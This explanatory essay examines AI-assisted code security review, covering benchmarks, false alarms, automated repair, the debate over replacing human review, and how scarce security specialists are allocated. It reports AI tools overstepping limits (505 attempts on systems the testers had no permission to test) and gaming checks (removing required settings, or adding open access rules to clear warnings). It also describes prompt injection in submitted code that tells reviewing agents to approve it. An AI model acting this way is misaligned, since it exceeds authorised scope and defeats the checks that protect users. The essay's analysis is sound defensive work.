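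Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested AI models on past security flaws from their employer, Airbnb, in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. When the models reviewed 40 code changes that had introduced flaws, GPT-5.5 caught 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 18%. Opus didn't open any files in 12 of its 40 reviews, mostly because the change was small and looked harmless. When the models searched existing code for 49 known flaws, GPT-5.5 found 61%, Sonnet found 71% and Opus found 37%. The instructions for this search demanded thoroughness, while those for reviewing changes told the models to avoid raising theoretical problems.

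Newer models did better in a University of Illinois study. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 265 changes that had introduced flaws into nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The models caught from 32.5% of the flaws (MiniMax M3) to 78.1% (Grok 4.6). Claude Opus 5.5 caught 74.0%, and each review took under 90 seconds and cost an estimated $0.44. Opus 5.5 also graded all the answers, including its own, but a second model agreed with 97% of its verdicts.

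Neither test measured false alarms, but Yang and colleagues had the models review the same changes after a repair. Depending on the model, 60% to 97% of these reviews still reported a problem. Many of those problems may have been real, but a user who waited for a report with no findings might never publish anything.

Other evidence suggests that false alarms are common. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false alarm rates of 15% to 46% for the best-known models when they judged single functions. The paper promotes a specialised model with a rate of 9.7%. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 49% to 90% for agents using freely available models, which did worse than the static analysis tool Bandit.

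In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested PRGuard, a reviewer they had built. Using a DeepSeek model, it blocked 49 of 63 flawed changes (78%) and 4 of 50 sound ones (8%). At those rates, its approval would cut the odds that a change is flawed to about a quarter of what they were before the review. However, 37 of the flawed changes visibly removed a protection, and PRGuard blocked only 16 of the other 26 (62%).

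A reviewer can also block a flawed change for the wrong reason. In one case, a missing ownership check let users of one project reach another project's data. The reviewer blocked the change but reported only that a secret might appear in the browser. If the practice owner had an agent fix the reported problem, the site would still go live without the ownership check.

Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard with CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, on 14 changes in which a protection was missing. Each blocked nine, but PRGuard named the actual flaw in nine cases and CodeRabbit in three. The comparison is biased towards PRGuard, because another version of it had discovered nine of the 14 flaws. But Yang and colleagues found similar misdiagnoses. In 68% of the misses, the AI had reported a different problem in the right file.

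### Can a tool repair what it finds?

If the user can't interpret a warning, the tool can pass it to a coding model. Surikov (2026) tested an automated version of this in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, using four Claude models and 26 programming tasks. A model writes a program, two scanners and a second AI check look for flaws, and software adds examples of real attacks and advice on prevention. The model then rewrites the program, and the scanners check it again.

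The average number of scanner findings per program fell by 42% when the model received only the AI check's findings and by 57% when it also received the scanners' findings. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced a new type of finding, so a repair needs checking as much as the original code does.

Nobody tested whether the programs repaired by Surikov's pipeline still worked or resisted an attack. The same scanners were used to guide the repairs and to evaluate them, so a model could score well by removing whatever triggered a warning. Lunghi and colleagues found that, on RiskyPy, methods that used scanner warnings significantly raised the share of working programs without warnings in all 12 comparisons, but significantly improved security, as assessed by a separate judge, in only two. Surikov's pipeline may therefore improve security much less than its reduction in warnings suggests.

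Models also tend to follow incorrect warnings. In 79 of 83 cases, the models that Lunghi and colleagues tested removed a network setting that the BaxBench tasks required, which made the server unreachable, even though their instructions gave priority to the task. With one method, the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. On RiskyPy, where the warnings fitted the tasks better, the same method raised that share from 52.5% to 64.4%. Asking the model to criticise its own code without a scanner did almost as well.

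An automatic repair is much safer if a release gate follows it. After the agent adds an access rule to the practice's table, the gate can check that customers can still see their own appointments and that strangers can't see any. If either check fails, the agent can try again while the site stays offline.

### Is human code review over?

If AI can find and repair flaws, people may not need to read code at all. Monperrus argued in *The End of Code Review* (June 2026) that AI agents should replace mandatory human review for most changes.

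Monperrus argues that agents can serve every purpose of code review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge within a team, faster and more cheaply than people. Monperrus also claims that human review of AI-written code gives false assurance, because the code looks plausible and there is too much of it to read closely. Developers at large organisations, according to Monperrus, spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews, which find fewer additional defects as agents improve. The proposal is for a separate agent to review each change, with people deciding only when the agent is unsure, the risk is high or the law requires a named person.

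The claim about false assurance fits the experiments in which programmers missed planted flaws. The tests of AI reviewers also give Monperrus some support, because every flaw in the Airbnb and Illinois tests had got past whatever review the code received at the time. But the tests leave out the flaws that people did catch, so they can't show whether human or AI reviewers are better overall.

AI reviewers are weakest at finding flaws that depend on what the business wants. All three models in the Airbnb test consistently missed flaws in business logic. They also missed cases where a program revealed internal information, because nothing in the code marked it as internal. A human programmer who hadn't been told the company's rules would do no better. Monperrus accepts that people must still handle changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given.

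The model that reviews the code may also share the blind spots of the one that wrote it. In each of Surikov's runs, a single model did both jobs. Monperrus proposes using several independent agents and specialised security models. Yang and colleagues' results show that adding models helps only up to a point. The four best models together found 241 of the 265 flaws, and adding the other four raised the total by just one. All eight missed the remaining 23, but if their mistakes were independent, we would expect them all to miss fewer than one. Some of the 23 may reflect errors by the judge. More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If four reviewers each wrongly blocked 8% of sound changes, independently of one another, and any of them could stop a release, together they would block 28% of sound changes.

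Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them instructed to look for errors, all agreed that OpenSSL had a flaw, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

Attackers are the hardest problem for Monperrus's proposal. They can hide instructions in the code they submit that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and Monperrus concedes that no complete defence exists. An attacker can also run the same commercial reviewer privately and revise the code until it passes. If the reviewer caught 78% of attempts and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give the attacker a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. A gate that requests the customer table as a stranger is much harder to fool, because comments in the code don't affect whether the database returns the records.

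So Monperrus is more convincing about the weakness of human review than about the strength of its replacement. The 23 flaws that every model missed are a good reason to keep expert reviewers for code that many people depend on. But the practice owner was never going to read the code, and is much better off with an AI reviewer than with none.

### What to do with a warning the user can't assess

Suppose the app builder shows the practice owner the warning "RLS is disabled" for the customer table. The owner may ignore it because the site works, or ask the agent to remove the warning. The agent may then add a rule that gives everyone access, which clears the warning but leaves the table exposed.

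The tool should settle as many security questions as it can without the owner. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists a Supabase function that reports missing access rules directly to the coding agent. For the customer table, the agent should add the standard rule and let the gate test it. If the answer depends on what the owner wants, the tool should ask in everyday words. If the tool can neither confirm nor rule out a serious flaw, it should block the release and send the finding to a specialist.

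In the example with 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, a reviewer with PRGuard's overall rates would flag 78 of the flawed outputs and 72 of the sound ones. A layperson couldn't tell these apart, but the specialist from the earlier example, who needs half an hour per output and catches 80% of flaws, could check all 150 in 75 hours instead of spending 500 hours on all 1,000. In total, 38 flaws would go undetected, compared with 20 if the specialist reviewed everything. While the specialist works, the platform could publish the parts of the practice's site that don't use customer data.

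## Which checks need a specialist, and are there enough of them?

A specialist who checks the AI reviewer's 150 reports needs to know how the organisation works and who might want to attack it, as well as how to read code. Whether a report is right often depends on those facts, which aren't in the program.

### What still takes a trained person

Threat modelling means working out who might attack a system, what they would want and how they could get it. The physiotherapy practice's most likely attacker may be a patient's former partner who wants to know when she has an appointment, or a former receptionist whose login still works, rather than a hacker. A specialist knows to ask about such people, whom the owner already knows.

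AI can draft part of a threat model. In the system that *ThreatForest* (2026) describes, AI models read a project's code and draw up trees of possible attacks, and an expert then flags the threats that don't apply. But it is easier to rule out threats that don't apply than to think of missing ones, and the missing ones may well involve people. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three threat-modelling methods, and each got its lowest score for identifying threats that arise from how people and technology interact.

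An organisation needs a specialist to check its access rules when they are unusual. *ABSENTIA* (2026) gives the example of a program that shows an invoice to any signed-in user without checking that it belongs to them. This is a serious flaw in an online shop but may be fine in an accounts department where everyone works on every invoice. The practice owner can say who should see what, but may not think of exceptions, such as a therapist who covers for a colleague for two weeks and keeps access to the colleague's patients for years.

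AI reviewers can also mistake other code for a permission check. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) describes a previously unknown flaw in a popular business-intelligence platform. When the researchers showed an AI model the code and asked it to find authorisation flaws, it reported none. When they asked whether the program restricted who could delete data, it pointed to a condition that only looked like a check.

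Somebody also has to settle disputes over a tool's findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares severity ratings for 27 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software. The model rated eight as critical, but only one of those was still rated critical after review by outside scorers and the software's maintainers. Overall, the model overstated the severity of 13 flaws and understated the severity of one. For a flaw in Temporal Server, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' workflows. The maintainers rated the flaw as low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

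These downgrades depended on how people deploy the software, which is hard to tell from source code. Maintainers know this best, but they have a reason to play down flaws in their own work. For another product, MinIO, the model's rating was critical, an outside security firm's was high and the maintainers' was medium. A non-expert who received these three ratings would have no basis for choosing between them.

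### How much do specialists miss?

Specialists find serious flaws, but each finds only some of them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals each spend at least ten hours trying to break into a university network of about 8,000 computers, with permission. Each found at least one critical flaw. Together they found 49 different flaws, but no individual found more than 13, and most of the flaws were found by only one or two people each. An AI agent built on 2025 models found nine and came second overall.

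The 13 out of 49 result isn't a catch rate for reviewing a single app, because the network was too large for anyone to find everything in so little time. But people also miss a lot when they inspect much smaller targets. In *Inspection Guidelines to Identify Security Design Flaws* (2019), participants searched software designs for 48 known security flaws. On average, they found about 24 and made two false reports. A specialist's report of a flaw is therefore more reliable than a specialist's failure to find one.

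AI help makes testers more productive. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with testing experience, paired those with similar levels of experience, and gave one person in each pair a coding agent. Each participant had eight hours to attack a copy of the same practice network.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of confirmed flaws per person | 15.3 | 5.6 |
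| People who found flaws in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Different flaws found by the whole group | 104 | 62 |
| Reported flaws that experts had to check | 411 | 139 |
| Share of reported flaws that the experts rejected | 25.5% | 19% |
| People who tested systems they had no permission to test | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The group without AI still found 16 flaws that the AI-assisted group missed, 11 of them high or critical. One reason may be that the AI led its users along similar paths. Of the 13 AI-assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same application. Two testers without AI got in through a network gateway, which only one AI-assisted tester tried, unsuccessfully. For a release that could expose thousands of patient records, a client would be better off hiring two testers who work differently from each other than two who use the same AI.

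The AI-assisted group also produced three times as many reports for somebody to check. It made 505 attempts on forbidden systems, compared with eight in the other group. Such attempts could be a serious problem for a small client whose website shares a server with other businesses. Yu and colleagues recommend using network controls to enforce the limits of a test, because instructions to the AI and supervision by the tester often failed.

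Many specialists are wary of relying too much on AI. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people in security operations, where staff watch networks for attacks. Most valued AI for routine work such as writing reports but rejected it for core decisions such as detecting attacks. They usually worry about false alarms, but as they delegated more to AI, they began to worry more about missed attacks.

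### Two engineers and 400 changes a week

Suppose a firm's staff use AI to produce 400 changes to its software each week. The firm has two security engineers, and each review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 300 hours. If each engineer can spend 30 hours a week on reviews, together they can complete 80.

The example also needs estimates of how many changes are flawed and how many of those flaws reviewers catch. Surikov cites an analysis of 7,703 public GitHub files attributed to AI, of which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness. A change isn't the same as a file, but 10% is a reasonable round figure, which gives 40 flawed changes a week. As a rough guide to the catch rate, about 62% of the reviewers who knew to look for security problems in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues found the weak cryptographic method, and 46% found the revealing error message. Security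 engineers may do better than these developers, but design inspectors found only half the flaws, so the example uses 60%.

Finally, assume that 80 of the 400 changes touch logins, payments, personal data or public access, and that 30% of these sensitive changes are flawed, compared with 5% of the rest. The table leaves out false alarms and the time needed to check repairs.

| What the engineers review | Flaws caught each week | Flaws released each week | Delay |
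|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with ten engineers | 24 | 16 | Days |
| Everything, with two engineers | 5 | 3, with 32 more in the queue | 16 weeks after the first month |
| A random sample of 80 | 5 | 35 | Days for the sample, none for the rest |
| The 80 sensitive changes | 14 | 26 | Days for these, none for the rest |
| 80 changes chosen by a poor rule | 5 | 35 | Days for these, none for the rest |

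If two engineers must approve every change, few flaws are released, but only because four-fifths of the changes are held in a queue that grows by 320 a week. The engineers could keep up by limiting each review to nine minutes, but they would then have to catch more than 36% of the flaws to do better than carefully reviewing only the sensitive changes.

Reviewing the sensitive changes catches three times as many flaws as reviewing a random sample, in the same number of hours. These are probably also the flaws that would do the most damage. But the gain depends on sending the engineers the right changes. The poor rule in the last row searches each change's description for words such as "login" and "payment". It picks 80 changes, but 60 of them only alter things like the colour of the login button, and 60 sensitive changes with less obvious descriptions are released unreviewed. The engineers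 spend the same number of hours and catch hardly any more flaws than they would in a random sample.

Engineers can't easily tell a poor rule from a good one, because they never see the changes it doesn't send them. To check, they can use ten of their 80 reviews on a random sample of those changes. Over half a year, these random checks would find about eight flaws with the good rule and about 15 with the poor one. The engineers would catch roughly two fewer flaws a week among the sensitive changes.

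If the firm hired a third engineer to review another 40 ordinary changes a week, it would catch only about one more flaw a week. If the new engineer instead rechecked 40 sensitive changes that a colleague had approved, they would catch three or four, provided the two engineers' mistakes were independent. Some flaws are hard for everyone to spot, so the real number would be lower, but rechecking would still be the better use of time if the new engineer caught more than a fifth of the flaws the first had missed.

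The firm also has little room for growth. If sensitive changes rose from 80 to 100 a week, then after two months a new one would wait two weeks for review.

### A real queue of 31,000 findings

Anthropic has met this problem on a much larger scale when searching for flaws in open-source software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) calls independent human review the "rate limiting step". By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. In late May, according to Help Net Security, the figures were 23,019 and 1,900. The firms reviewed more than 4,000 findings in between, but the number they hadn't reviewed rose from about 21,000 to 31,600. The comparison is rough, since the later count may cover more models, and Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without outside review.

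The human check may still be needed even though the firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to the most serious findings, so the remaining ones may include more false alarms. The figure also counts real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

Adding reviewers wouldn't clear the backlog by itself, because someone also has to fix the software. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports by November, and Anthropic knew of 629 fixes. In the security company Echo's July 2026 survey of more than 80 senior US security leaders, 37% said their biggest obstacle to securing the software they depend on was finding more flaws than they could fix.

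### Who decides that a case needs an expert?

The person who made a change is badly placed to decide whether it needs a specialist. A user who doesn't know that a database table can be open to strangers won't ask anyone to check it. Programmers have a similar problem. Bappy and colleagues found that developers trusted AI-written code about equally whether it was routine or critical to security, and the tool gave no sign that the risks differed.

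Software can often decide instead, based on what a change does. Regardless of how the author describes a change, the software can send it to the engineers if it alters a database permission, adds a page that works without a login, or reads from a table of customer records. This would catch most of the sensitive changes that the keyword rule missed. It would still miss a change that makes existing data sensitive, such as when a practice starts using a "notes" field for diagnoses.

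An AI model can help choose which cases a specialist reviews, but it shouldn't be able to remove cases from the list by itself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which coding agents filtered out most of the false alarms from security scanners but also risked discarding real flaws. The system in *Suspected Until Inspected* limits that risk. Its AI model may flag any access to data as suspicious, but only a formal check of the code can clear it. A firm could likewise let the model add changes to the queue that the fixed rule missed, but not remove any.

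### Senior approval at Amazon

Some companies use seniority to decide who must check AI-assisted work. In March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site, The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that the company's junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false. It also says that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

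Other reports describe a rule based on what a change affects. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most important systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before release. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, containing a promise of "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the shopping site. The Stack reported that Amazon's cloud division had separately introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after a disruption to one of its services, but that the company didn't say who counts as a peer. None of these accounts reports whether the extra reviews prevented any failures.

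Requiring senior engineers to review changes to critical systems makes more sense than requiring them to review AI-assisted changes. Where staff write nearly everything with AI, the rule for AI-assisted changes means senior engineers must review nearly everything, and they face the same queue as the two engineers in the example. That rule would also miss a case like the wiki incident if the engineer typed the change by hand after reading the AI's advice.

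Senior engineers may be good at preventing outages, because they remember how the system failed before. But in the code review experiments, years of experience didn't reliably predict who would find security flaws. A firm that wants sign-off to protect its customers' data should choose approvers by testing them on known flaws.

Firms can also save specialists' time by letting non-programmers publish only on an approved platform. A specialist sets up the login, private storage and access rules once, and staff build their apps inside those limits. Koul and colleagues recommend templates of this kind. The specialist then needs to review only the apps that need something the platform doesn't allow, such as a page for outside customers. A flaw in the template would affect every app, so the template deserves more than one review.

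### People with no specialist to call

Sole traders and hobbyists have no security engineers to review their work. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* assumes that people who write code with AI will probably also review it with AI, and for many of them that is the only review they can get.

Such a review can be worth having. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical solver to prove that pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked each model to review its own code for security. The models recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases, while CodeQL, a widely used scanner, found none. All the code was vulnerable, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Even if they raised none, a clean report would cut the odds of such a flaw to about a fifth of what they were before the review.

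How the user asks seems to matter. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, telling an agent to review its own changes barely reduced the number of vulnerabilities. The tasks differed in many ways, but a separate request that names security is a sensible precaution and takes almost no effort. Some of the professionals Bappy and colleagues interviewed had started making such requests and restricting what their agents may do on their own initiative.

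Users who can't consult an expert can also reduce the harm a missed flaw could do. A hobbyist's puzzle game needs no security review if it stores nothing about its players and has no access to anything else. The practice owner could link to an established booking service and leave customer records out of the new site. This takes no security knowledge and protects against flaws that an AI reviewer would miss.

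If a business does need its own app for personal data, its owner may be able to share a specialist with others. Suppose a physiotherapists' association pays for one appointment template, and 200 practices use it without changing the access rules. Even if a thorough review cost €5,000, ten times the price in the earlier example, each practice's share would be €25. An owner who asked an AI to add a feature to the template could easily undo the protection, so the template should lock its access rules and send any request to change them to the association's specialist.
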